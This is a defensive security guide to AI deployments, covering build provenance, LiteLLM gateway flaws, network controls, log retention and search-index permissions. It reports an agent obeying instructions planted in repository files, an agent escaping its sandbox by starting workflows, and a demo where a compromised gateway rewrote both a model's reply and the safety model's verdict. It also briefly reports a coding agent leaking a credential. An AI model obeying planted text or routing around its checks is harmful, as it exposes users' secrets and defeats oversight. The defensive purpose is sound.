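| Evidence | What it proves if the check succeeds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | The upload used a token issued to the pipeline named by the project | Someone may have altered that pipeline or stolen its token during the run |
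| Signature | The file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key or identity signed it | The signer may have signed something malicious |
| Provenance attestation | The build platform recorded this source and this pipeline as the file's origin | The source or the pipeline's instructions may be malicious |
| SLSA Build L1 | A record exists of how the package was built | The record may be false, since nobody has to sign it |
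| SLSA Build L2 | A hosted build platform produced and signed the record, so later changes to the package are detectable | Someone may have interfered during the build |
| SLSA Build L3 | The platform is also hardened, for example by keeping builds apart and the signing key away from build steps | The platform may have correctly built what a malicious instruction told it to build |

All of this evidence concerns where software came from. If an attacker changes the real pipeline's instructions, the platform follows them and signs an accurate record of the build. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, through the project's own release pipeline. They hijacked the short-lived identity tokens that were supposed to make publishing safer. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls it the first documented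 case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance, and StepSecurity found that the packages met Build L3. Checking the provenance would not have revealed the attack, because it correctly showed that the packages came from TanStack's pipeline.

LiteLLM's October release had a similar problem. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* explains that the attacker added one line to the build configuration, which put three extra files into the finished packages. The source code at the release tag was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the extra files. Someone who rebuilt the package from that tag on a separate machine and compared the contents would have found them.

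Signatures and provenance are still worth having because they would expose a package that someone uploaded from outside the pipeline with a stolen key, as happened to LiteLLM in March, if users require a record naming the expected repository and workflow. Checking only that a package has some valid record is much weaker, since an attacker can produce one with their own pipeline.

Evidence about the source can fill part of the gap. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification adds a Source track, which includes the history of the code at its second level and continuous enforcement of technical controls at its third. A project at the third level would have to show that its controls stayed on, which would have been difficult for LiteLLM once the attacker disabled the branch rules.

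Requiring human approval outside the pipeline helps protect releases if the pipeline is hijacked. Since May, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The approval should require something that an attacker with a stolen token doesn't have, such as the physical device that LiteLLM had stopped requiring. The approver should also inspect the finished package, because the source may look normal even if the package has been tampered with.

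Users can also wait before installing a new version. Dependabot now waits three days after a release before proposing it, except for security updates. LiteLLM's malicious October version would have been gone long before Dependabot proposed it. The delay doesn't protect a pipeline that always installs the latest version automatically. And if everyone waited three days, fewer people would discover malicious releases early.

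### AI agents inside pipelines

Teams now use agents in pipelines to review proposed code, sort bug reports and repair failed builds. Anyone who can open an issue or a pull request can give such an agent text to read, and the runner may hold secrets while the agent reads that text. The agent that leaked private code in the 2025 GitHub case described earlier had only a user's GitHub token. An agent on a release runner could also have access to publishing tokens and cloud credentials.

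In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), Goel, of Microsoft, gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including one for shell commands and one for running a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple defence. Without protection, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs of one scenario. In all ten runs of another, a pipeline script sent secrets out. The agent also used shell commands in 40% of runs of a task that needed only file access.

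The defences, such as filtering repository text and removing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour. The 90% figure comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Goel also designed the scenarios to bring out these faults, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment shows that the attack can work on a fairly ordinary setup, but not how often it succeeds in real pipelines.

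Goel also points out that a sandbox around the agent may provide little protection if the agent can start workflows. The workflow runs outside the sandbox, often with production credentials, and its log may contain tokens that the agent can read. An agent that can edit a script and start the workflow that runs it effectively has the workflow's permissions.

#### Separating the duties

An attack does much less damage if no job that reads strangers' text also holds valuable secrets and can change the code. For an agent that reviews pull requests, developers can split the work into jobs that each run on a separate, clean runner.

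1. The review job runs the agent with a read-only token and no publishing or cloud credentials. It treats the proposed change as text and never executes it. The agent writes its comments to a file.
2. The comment job uses ordinary code to check the file's size and format, then posts the comments. Its token can write to pull requests but not to the code, and no model runs in it.
3. The release job starts only from a protected branch, after a person has approved it. It takes no files, cached data or text from the other jobs.

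The review job needs at least one secret, the key the agent uses to call a model. Runs for outsiders' pull requests get no secrets under the safe `pull_request` event, so a team may be tempted to switch to `pull_request_target` to supply the key. If it does, the key should be a gateway's virtual key with a small budget and access to one model, so that a successful injection exposes a few dollars of credit rather than the whole provider account. The agent also shouldn't have a shell in that job.

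GitHub's settings can enforce parts of this division. The rules on who may start workflows apply to apps and to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, so an administrator can keep agents from starting a release. A "code owners" rule can require a named person's approval for any change to the workflow files, including one an agent proposes. That rule takes effect only at the merge, so the secrets also need to be stored in an environment that rejects unmerged branches.

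Planted text can still lead the agent to recommend a bad change, so the agent's approval shouldn't count towards the required reviews. The person who gives the final approval should read the change itself, because the attacker's text may also have influenced the agent's summary.

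## Closing network paths to gateways, model servers and agent platforms

Even clean software from a pipeline has to accept connections once it is running. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow deployment (which answers questions from an organisation's documents) and a Kestra deployment (which schedules automated workflows). The attackers got in by different routes, but in all three cases they tried to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the victim's computers.

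Network controls limit who can connect to a gateway, model server or agent platform, and where that service can connect. They can block attacks on an unreported flaw before a patch is available. The flaws researchers reported in LiteLLM's gateway in 2026 are a useful test of these controls because the attacks took several routes.

### What the LiteLLM flaws exposed

A CVE number is the public identifier of one known software flaw.

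| Flaw | Who could use it | What it exposed | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, in the check of callers' keys | Anyone who could connect to the gateway | The database, including virtual keys, provider keys and settings | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271, in the preview of new MCP servers | Anyone with a valid key, and later anyone who could connect | Control of the gateway process and every secret it could read | 1.83.7, with Starlette 1.0.1 |
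| CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217, used together | Anyone with an ordinary user account | Administrator rights, then control of the server | 1.83.14 |
| A variant of CVE-2024-6587, in the connection test | Anyone, if the master key was missing or was the documentation's example | Secrets in the gateway's environment variables, including the master key | 1.83.14 or slightly earlier |

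Upgrading to 1.83.14 closed all of these but left the gateway vulnerable to CVE-2026-59822, a login bypass in versions before 1.84.0. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers attacks on this flaw.

#### The database flaw

In affected versions, the gateway pasted the caller's key into a database query, so a caller could add a query of their own. The gateway ran the query before it decided whether the key was valid, so an attacker didn't need a valid key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker might also have been able to change the database. LiteLLM says the practical impact depended on network exposure, database permissions and what the operator had stored.

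According to Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, Sysdig recorded the first attack on the LiteLLM flaw early on a Sunday, 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global advisory database on Friday afternoon. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own repository almost four days before that listing, with a fixed version already available. Teams that watched the repository therefore had more than five days to upgrade before the attack, instead of the 36 hours left to teams that waited for an automatic alert.

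The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and the gateway's environment settings, and corrected the capitalisation of a table name after a first attempt failed. Clark saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys, but the settings table often contains the master key, which can decrypt them if the operator never set a separate encryption key.

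CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set 11 May as the deadline for action. An operator who waited for the listing would have acted about two weeks after the first recorded attack.

#### The MCP preview flaw

The LiteLLM gateway lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings. Some MCP servers run as programs on the gateway's machine, and the test started whatever program the caller specified. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' explanation that the gateway required a valid key but didn't check the caller's role, so even the least privileged user could run commands.

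LiteLLM described the same preview functions under another number, CVE-2026-30623, and assured users that nobody could exploit them without logging in. Within weeks this was no longer true, because of a flaw in how Starlette, the web framework underneath the gateway, handled the host name in a request. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) confirmed on 1 June that an attacker could use this flaw to skip LiteLLM's login. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* shows that CISA added the preview flaw to its catalogue a week later, with a deadline of 22 June.

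Horizon3.ai says the fixed version, 1.83.7, was released on 8 May, but that must be wrong because Clark linked to the release on 27 April. Anyone working out how long a gateway was exposed needs the correct date.

#### From ordinary user to administrator

The chain of three flaws began with a setting meant to restrict a key. A user could list the parts of the gateway that a new key could call, but in one place the code treated the list as permission, so a user who listed everything got a key that could call administrators' functions. With that key, the user could change their own account's role to administrator. As an administrator, the user could then upload code for a guardrail filter and escape the restrictions on what that code could do.

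Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that each check relied on an earlier one having worked. Obsidian reported the problems on 19 February. LiteLLM restricted the guardrail functions to administrators within days, but the complete fix didn't arrive until version 1.83.14. Obsidian dates that release to 25 April, while The Hacker News (2026) cites GitHub's date of 2 May.

An attacker who controls the server gets the provider keys, the database password and the text of conversations. They can also change what the model appears to have answered. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security routed the coding tool Claude Code through a compromised gateway and replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command. Claude Code was in a mode where a model approves commands in place of the developer. That safety check went through the same gateway, so the researchers rewrote its result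 too. They gained control of the developer's laptop after the developer had typed only "hello".

A graph of credentials therefore needs an arrow from the gateway to every machine where an agent acts on the gateway's answers.

### Why a patched gateway falls to its master key

Anyone with the master key has administrator rights, which include making the gateway start programs. Since April, LiteLLM has restricted which launchers an MCP server can use, but the permitted ones include Python, Node and Docker, each of which can run almost anything. On version 1.88.0, which had all the fixes in the table, Obsidian used an administrator account to register an MCP server and got control of the gateway's machine. The company calls this a trade-off and not a bug, so no patch will remove it, and advises operators to treat administrator rights as access to the machine.

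Many operators never replace LiteLLM's default master key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM servers in February and found that 294 of them, nearly one in ten, accepted the default key. Patching promptly would not have protected those servers. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes attackers guessing the default key and similar placeholders.

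Restricting where the master key works is the best protection if it leaks. If the gateway accepts administrative requests only from one internal network, someone who finds the key in an old commit also has to break into that network to use it. LiteLLM doesn't tie keys to an IP address by default, so the operator has to enforce the restriction with a firewall or proxy.

### List what answers from the internet

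The first step is to list the organisation's domain names and every public address in its cloud accounts, including those of load balancers. Someone then scans those addresses, and no others, from a connection outside the organisation. The scan should cover both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and all ports, because gateways and model servers often use unusual ones (LiteLLM normally uses 4000).

A service that asks for a login still belongs on the list. The database flaw was in the login check, so a request that the gateway would have rejected could still read the database. Clark also points out that application teams often set up gateways without a security review, so whoever runs the scan will probably find some that nobody mentioned.

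Closing a public port stops outsiders from reaching any flaw behind it, including every flaw in the table, unless they have already broken into something inside the network. It also cuts off remote staff, outside partners and hosted applications that call the gateway, so they need a private connection or a proxy that checks their identity before forwarding their requests. Administrators can test the change by repeating the scan from outside, then making a normal model call over the approved route. A scan can miss a service that responds only to the right host name, so each known name needs its own check.

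### Separate administration from ordinary use

Applications need to send prompts and receive answers, but they rarely need to create users, add models or test connections. A proxy in front of the gateway can pass on only the requests that applications need, while administrators use another address that is open only to their own network. The UK Ministry of Justice goes further by running a separate deployment for administrators.

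Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* counts 2,721 malicious requests to the company's decoy servers between April and June, of which 2,705 used the connection test or the function for adding models. A proxy that forwarded only model calls would have rejected all 2,705. It would also have blocked the MCP preview and the later steps of the three-flaw chain.

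The database flaw is a clear exception, because the attacker used the same function as every application that sends a prompt. Separate deployments don't help much against this flaw if they share a database, since the attacker can read the administrators' keys through the deployment that handles prompts.

People who create their own virtual keys will lose that ability unless the operator leaves the key-creation function open or provides a form that creates keys for them. The proxy's list should name permitted functions, because a list of forbidden ones will miss any that the next release adds. The operator can test the proxy by requesting an administrator's page from an application's machine with an ordinary key. The proxy should refuse the request, and the gateway's log should not show it. If the gateway refused it instead, the request got through the proxy and could have reached a flaw in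 the gateway.

### Require authentication inside the network

Firewalls at the edge of a network don't stop an intruder who already controls a machine inside it, perhaps through a malicious package. Every internal service that holds data or runs code, including model servers, caches and the stores that agents search, should therefore check who is calling.

Ray is an open-source tool for spreading AI work across many computers. Its job interface runs code that callers send it, and by default it didn't require a login. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using Ray clusters exposed to the internet since at least September 2023 to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

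Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputed that the missing login was a flaw. Its documentation said that Ray was meant only for strictly controlled networks. That is fair, since Ray is designed to run submitted code, but many users evidently didn't follow the documentation. In November 2025 Oligo described a second wave of attacks, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread through clusters and turned them into a mining network that searched for more victims. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. Some may have been decoys or duplicates, but even a small fraction would give attackers a lot of computing power.

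The maintainers also assume that everything in a controlled network can be trusted. On a cluster without logins, anyone who compromises one notebook or test server can run code on all the others. Ray has since added a token check, but operators have to switch it on.

Requiring logins inside the network will break monitoring tools, health checks and old scripts that call services anonymously. A team can record those callers for a week or two before enforcing the rule. It should then test the rule from a neighbouring machine with no credential, with a made-up key and with any example key from the documentation. All three attempts should fail. The made-up key is worth testing because Zenity Labs found that a LiteLLM server with no master key accepted any token.

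For a gateway, the operator can add a proxy that requires a certificate from each calling program. A caller without a certificate never reaches the gateway's own key check, so the proxy would have protected even a gateway with the database flaw.

### Block the cloud metadata service

Programs on a cloud machine can query a metadata service at a special local address for details about the machine, which can include short-lived credentials for the machine's role. An attacker who can't run code on the machine may still be able to make a program there fetch that address, an attack called server-side request forgery.

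LiteLLM was vulnerable to this because callers could choose the address the gateway sent a model request to. Zenity recorded 16 attempts to abuse the main chat function this way. It says in one place that all 16 targeted the metadata service, but its detailed list shows that 14 did and the other two went to the attacker's own server. The 2024 fix checked for the address only at the top level of the request, so attackers could still place it one level down in the connection test.

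Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to first obtain a session token with a different type of request. A gateway that can only forward chat requests can't do that, so turning off the older version stops the simple attack. Someone who can run commands on the machine can still request a token, so the operator also has to block the gateway's process or container from reaching the address and give the machine's role as few permissions as possible.

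An ordinary cloud firewall may not block access to the metadata service. Amazon's security groups, for example, don't filter that traffic, so operators have to block it on the machine, on the container or in the metadata settings.

Blocking the cloud metadata service breaks any program that relies on the machine's role, and older software may not support the newer version of the service. Google's Kubernetes service also delivers workload identities through the same address, so a complete block there would remove the safer credential too. An administrator can test the block by requesting the role's name from inside the gateway's container. The request should fail, but the gateway should still be able to call a cloud model with its own identity. New machines need the same test because an administrator may have changed only the old ones.

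### Allow outgoing connections only to named destinations

A gateway only needs to call its model providers, its database, a sign-in service and perhaps a few tools, so operators can block all other outbound connections. This stops many attacks even after the attacker has found a flaw, because the attacker still has to send the stolen secrets somewhere or fetch more software.

In the connection-test attacks, the attackers tried to make the gateway send its master key to one of two servers they controlled, neither of which would have been on a list of permitted destinations. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that on 12 June the security company Darktrace saw an Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" behaving as if it were mining cryptocurrency. The same list would probably have interrupted this apparent mining.

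The drawback is that new providers, notification services and tools fail until someone adds them. MCP servers that download their code each time they start are a particular problem. Installing them in advance is better than permitting a whole package registry, which would also let an intruder download tools.

A test of the filter should try to reach a harmless website that isn't on the list of permitted sites, once by name and once by numeric address. Both attempts should fail, appear in the log and raise an alert. The test has to run from the gateway's own container, because a different machine may have different rules. Many filters rely on the site name that a program sends at the start of an encrypted connection, so malware can get through by sending a permitted name while connecting somewhere else. A proxy that looks up the address itself prevents this.

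#### When the attacker uses a permitted service

| What the attacker does | Does the list of destinations stop it? |
|---|---|
| Makes the gateway send its master key to an unknown server | Yes |
| Sends stolen secrets to Telegram, as in the wfx campaign | Yes, unless Telegram is on the list |
| Fetches malicious code from GitLab or GitHub, as in the second wave against Ray | Only if the list leaves out those sites |
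| Uploads data to their own account at a permitted model provider | No |
| Reads the database through CVE-2026-42208 | No, because the data comes back in the reply to the attacker's own request |

The model provider is the hardest destination to control because the gateway has to reach it to work. An attacker who can run code on the gateway can open an account with the same provider and send stolen files to that account as prompts or attachments. A filter that checks only the destination can't distinguish this traffic from ordinary use.

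The organisation can close much of this gap with a separate outgoing proxy that decrypts each request and replaces any key it contains with the organisation's own. Stolen data would then arrive in the organisation's account, where the attacker can't collect it without a credential. The proxy holds provider keys and handles every prompt unencrypted, so it needs protection at least as strong as the gateway's. Some cloud platforms offer a simpler option, a private connection that works only with the customer's own accounts.

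A team can test for this problem by opening a second account with its model provider and calling the provider from the gateway's machine with that account's key. If the call succeeds, an intruder could do the same.

### Two pieces of government guidance

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, recommends most of these measures. They include firewalls that allow only listed connections, authentication on the system's interfaces, and a distinction between users and administrators, who should sign in with more than one factor from dedicated workstations. Following the guidance would have kept outsiders from reaching the LiteLLM flaws, but not an employee with an ordinary account and access to the administrators' functions.

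Firewalls don't solve prompt injection. In a December 2025 article, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which took part in the 2024 guidance, argued that models have no reliable boundary between instructions and data, so these attacks may never be completely preventable. It recommended designing systems so that safeguards outside the model limit the damage.

For the assistant that reads customers' complaints, the 2024 advice would protect the gateway and the ticketing system from outsiders. But a malicious complaint breaks none of the network rules, because it arrives through a permitted form and the agent sends its requests to permitted tools. The later advice suggests limiting the tools, for example to one customer's record at a time. A team can test both layers by setting up invented records and submitting a complaint that asks the agent to copy another customer's record into a message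 to an outside address. The tool should block access to the second record, and if it doesn't, the outgoing filter should block the message.

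## Finding and reducing the sensitive data a deployment stores

If an intruder gets past the network controls, the damage depends partly on what data the deployment has stored. Software makes many of the copies of this data automatically, so people may not have decided to keep them or set a date for deleting them.

### The copies a deployment makes

After the assistant summarises a customer's complaint, parts of the text may remain in every place listed in this table. The last two columns describe common arrangements, which a team should replace with its own settings.

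| Copy | Who can usually read it | How long it usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in the gateway's log | Gateway administrators and anyone with the database password | Until someone deletes them, unless the operator set a limit |
| Prompts and answers at an outside provider | Some of the provider's staff, and any reseller in between | As long as the contract allows |
| Traces, which record each step of a request, including tool calls | Anyone with access to the monitoring system, often most developers | Weeks or months |
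| Cached answers | Any program that can connect to the cache | Minutes to days |
| Search index built from company documents | Its administrators and, through the answers, every user of the assistant | Until someone rebuilds it, even if the original has gone |
| Agent memory | The platform's administrators, and users who get the agent to recall it | Often indefinitely |
| Evaluation sets, saved examples for testing a model | Developers, wherever they have copied the files | Often indefinitely, because tests need stable examples |
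| Backups | Backup administrators | Often longer than the original |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, recommends limiting how long agent memory and search indexes keep data, and leaving personal data out of logs where necessary. Memory needs particular care if an agent serves several people, because the agent may repeat one customer's details to another months later.

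A team can find the copies its deployment keeps by submitting an invented complaint that contains a made-up phrase, then searching every store for that phrase the next day. Searching again after the deletion date will reveal any copies that should have been deleted. Searching a backup usually requires restoring it first.

The search should include retired systems. In November 2026 an intruder broke into a model server at NEAR AI, a model-hosting company. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an old deployment, as well as account details for about 100 users from a system behind a chat product that the company had already deprecated. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

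### Copies that suppliers hold

The exposure at 302.ai, an aggregator that gives customers access to many companies' models, is one of the few with a published count. In October, the news site Cybernews reported finding one of its cloud storage buckets open to the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) gives the same total and mentions business documents, while the headline of Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) rounds it up. The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, so a search for conversations alone would have missed nearly all of them. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but an owner who doesn't log downloads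 may be unable to rule it out.

Some providers offer "zero data retention", under which they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. Customers can't normally check this, but *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a partial test by the industrial security company Dragos. From July to November, researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and decoy credentials, including Amazon keys tied to empty accounts. If someone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers could identify the prompt it came from.

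*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three hosting providers, none of which knew about the breach. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys, some of which the attackers tested within hours. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had been marked for zero retention. An attacker inside a provider can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it, so a provider may leak data even if it keeps its promise not to store prompts.

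Data can also leak without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Sellers there could read customers' prompts by turning on request logging. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. MiniMax, a model developer, later acknowledged that its security monitoring had stored links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them. It said it had found no sign of other prompt content reaching third parties. A link alone can be sensitive if it lets anyone who has it open a private file.

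The Dragos results are a minimum, because a thief who copies a prompt without using the bait leaves no sign. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers, so they may not be the three that Dragos found breached.

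A supplier may also send prompts to its own suppliers. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that an incident at Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion's assistant. Customers should therefore ask who else processes their prompts. They can also put decoy keys in some of their requests, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use of those keys as an incident.

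Evaluation sets are easy to forget because developers often move them out of the production system. Together AI, another hosting company, collected samples of customers' prompts for testing, mainly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent published a credential for that repository, and an outsider used it to download the samples (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). The outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. A graph of credentials therefore needs an arrow from a store of prompts to every working credential that people have pasted into it.

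### How credentials get into logs

Logs can contain keys that people paste into prompts or that agents' tools print. They can also pick up credentials from logging code that copies too much. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (18 March 2026) describes an error of this kind that involved several steps.

1. An application called the gateway with its key in the authorization header, the part of a request that identifies the caller.
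2. LiteLLM kept the headers with its internal data about the request. It needed them during the call and did not intend to log them.
3. A custom guardrail checked the request. It should have returned a short result, but it returned all the request data, including the headers in plain text.
4. LiteLLM logged the guardrail's response without removing the headers.
5. The headers then appeared in the spend logs, which record usage and cost, and in traces. Any other monitoring tool that received the guardrail data could get them too.

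Administrators with access to spend data could read the keys in LiteLLM's interface, and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them in the traces. The traces were probably the more serious leak, because a gateway administrator can already create keys, while a developer who reads traces may have no other access to the gateway. Model calls kept working, so operators had no outage to investigate, and LiteLLM lists the duration as unknown.

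The flaw affected only operators whose guardrails returned the full request data or another object that contained the headers. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.82.3 and advised those operators to check which logs they had kept, replace any credentials that might be in them, and limit who could read the logs. Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.11)* (2026) describes an earlier LiteLLM flaw in which a failed health check could reveal unmasked authorization headers.

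Tracing tools can also record credentials. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* describes code that recorded the arguments of each LiteLLM call, including any provider key the application passed as an argument. The code did not record keys that LiteLLM read from environment variables. Braintrust's fix records only parameters known to be safe. This is more reliable than removing fields with names like "api_key", because a developer can give a secret any name. For the same reason, searching old traces for the usual field names can find leaked keys but can't prove that there are none.

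Upgrading Braintrust's software doesn't clean existing traces. A team that finds a key there should revoke it before deleting the record.

### Deciding what to keep

| Choice | What debugging loses | What an audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Don't record prompts and answers | Nobody can see the prompt behind a bad answer | There is no record of what the model told a customer, or of the text that misled an agent |
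| Mask secrets before writing | Faults that depend on the hidden value are hard to reproduce | Investigators may not know which key someone exposed |
| Restrict who can read | Developers have to wait for someone to fetch a record | Very little, if auditors keep their access |
| Delete after a set time | Faults that users report late, or that occur once a month, leave no examples | Evidence disappears if an intrusion goes unnoticed past the limit |
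| Encrypt with separate keys | Searching is slower, or requires decrypting the records first | All the records are lost if someone loses the key |

Teams can combine these choices by keeping the text of each request for less time than the facts about it. They might keep prompts and answers for a week but keep the time, model, cost, tools called and an identifier for the caller's key for a year. After the text is deleted, investigators could still work out which keys passed through a faulty logger, but not what the user asked. Someone also needs the authority to pause deletion during an investigation, and some industries are legally required to keep records for a minimum period.

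Masking works well for headers and other fields with a fixed purpose. Prompts are harder to mask because a filter can recognise the format of an Amazon key but will probably miss a password in an ordinary sentence. To help investigators, the software can replace each secret it finds with a fingerprint computed using a separate key. The same secret then gets the same fingerprint in every record, but a reader without the key can't recover the secret or test guesses at it.

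Masking code can also cause outages. In August, LiteLLM began passing its records of failed model calls through an existing masking function. That function couldn't handle a record that referred back to the list containing it, so the data roughly doubled with every retry. LiteLLM reported that between 7 and 9 September, one customer's model provider kept failing while its cache was unreachable. One process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and thousands of requests failed. Teams should test masking during simulated failures, when software retries most and writes its longest logs.

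Encryption protects stored text only if the decryption key is kept somewhere else. With public-key encryption, the gateway can hold a key that encrypts new records but can't decrypt old ones. An intruder who takes over the gateway can still read new prompts as they arrive, but not those already stored. Using a different key each week also makes deletion easier, because destroying a week's key makes that week's records unreadable, including in every backup.

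### What shorter retention saves

Suppose a gateway logs 100,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them contain a secret. The log gains 100 secrets a day and holds 9,000 after 90 days. If the gateway deletes entries after seven days, the log holds only 700, a reduction of 92%. The second column assumes that an intruder copies the log on arrival and keeps reading it for another 30 days.

| Arrangement | Secrets in the log | Secrets the intruder gets in 30 days |
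|---|---|---|
| Keep for 90 days | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Keep for 7 days | 700 | 3,700 |
| Keep for 90 days, mask nine in ten | 900 | 1,200 |
| Keep for 7 days, mask nine in ten | 70 | 370 |

Short retention helps most against a thief who copies the log once and leaves, but masking helps more against an intruder who stays for a month, because it also reduces the sensitive data the log collects each day.

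Backups can cancel most of the benefit. If the team backs up the seven-day log every night and keeps each backup for 90 days, the backups together cover 97 days and hold 9,700 secrets, more than the 90-day log held without backups.

These figures count each appearance of a secret separately. The number of different secrets may be much smaller, because an agent often sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so one pasted key can appear in dozens of records. Many of the keys may also have expired.

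### Search indexes that ignore document permissions

To let an assistant answer questions from company documents, software usually cuts the documents into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a user's question into numbers the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and adds them to the prompt.

The program that builds the search index often uses an account that can open every document. If it copies the text without the permissions, anyone's search can return any passage. An employee who asks why an office is closing might then get an answer from a board paper that only five people are allowed to open. Telling the model to keep board papers confidential is weak protection, because the text is already in the prompt and the user may be able to get the model to reveal it.

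Before the search passes any passages to the model, it should exclude those the user isn't allowed to read. Storing the list of permitted groups with each passage is fast, but the list goes out of date when someone changes teams. Checking with the original document system for every question is slower but uses current permissions. The answer cache needs the same restriction, or an answer prepared for a director could go to the next person who asks the same question.

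A team can test this with two accounts and a harmless document.

1. Write a document containing an invented fact, such as the budget of a project that doesn't exist, and let only the first account open it.
2. After the index updates, ask about the budget from the first account. The assistant should give the figure. If it doesn't, the document may not be in the index, and the rest of the test would prove nothing.
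3. Ask the identical question from the second account, which also tests the cache, then ask it in different words. Check the passages in the trace as well as the answer, because the model may have received the figure without mentioning it.
4. Remove the first account's access to the document and keep asking until the figure stops appearing. The delay is how long a former team member could go on reading.
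5. Restore access, confirm that the figure returns, then delete the document and look for the passage in the index itself.

Correct permissions don't protect against instructions planted in a document that the user is allowed to read. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since patched it. A team can repeat the planted-complaint test with an indexed document that contains instructions to reveal the invented budget. The first account is allowed to open both documents, so only the outgoing filter can stop the leak.

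## What security frameworks rank first

Testing a deployment's network, pipelines and data stores usually turns up more problems than a team can fix at once. Published security frameworks can help the team decide what to fix first, but they rank different things, so the top risk in one may have no equivalent in another.

| Kind of grading | Example | What a grade measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
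| Ordered list of risks | OWASP's "Top 10" lists | How serious experts consider a type of weakness across many organisations | Whether a particular organisation has that weakness |
| Priorities among protective outcomes | NIST's Cyber AI Profile | How soon an organisation should work towards a result, such as a current inventory | Which settings or products achieve the result |
| Levels of protection | RAND's security levels | How capable an attacker the defences should stop | Whether attackers of that kind are interested |
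| Catalogue of attacks | MITRE ATLAS | Nothing, since the entries have no ranks | How common or damaging each attack is |

The SLSA levels for build records belong with RAND's, although they grade how hard a record is to falsify.

### How OWASP's lists get their order

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, written mostly by volunteers. It is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. It now publishes similar lists for machine identities, pipelines, applications built on language models, and AI agents.

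The machine-identity list has the best-documented method. Skverer (2025) explains in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that experts from five security companies, including Astrix, reviewed breaches and industry reports and drew on their own experience. They rated each risk on how easily an attacker could exploit it, how common it is, how hard it is to detect and how much damage it could do. They scored each factor from 1 to 3, according to *ランキング基準*, an unofficial Japanese translation of the criteria. The experts assumed that the organisation already had the weakness, that the attacker knew how to use it and that the worst outcome would follow. They left out the likelihood of particular threats and anything specific to one organisation.

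These assumptions make the list usable anywhere, but they also make its order sensitive to single judgements. OWASP's 2017 list of web risks averaged the first three scores and multiplied the result by the score for damage. Under that formula, a weakness with scores of 3, 2 and 2 and severe damage (3) gets 7.0. If the experts call the damage moderate (2), the total drops by a third, to 4.7. Worst-case scoring also makes risks harder to tell apart, because almost any weakness in a machine credential is disastrous if the credential belongs to an administrator.

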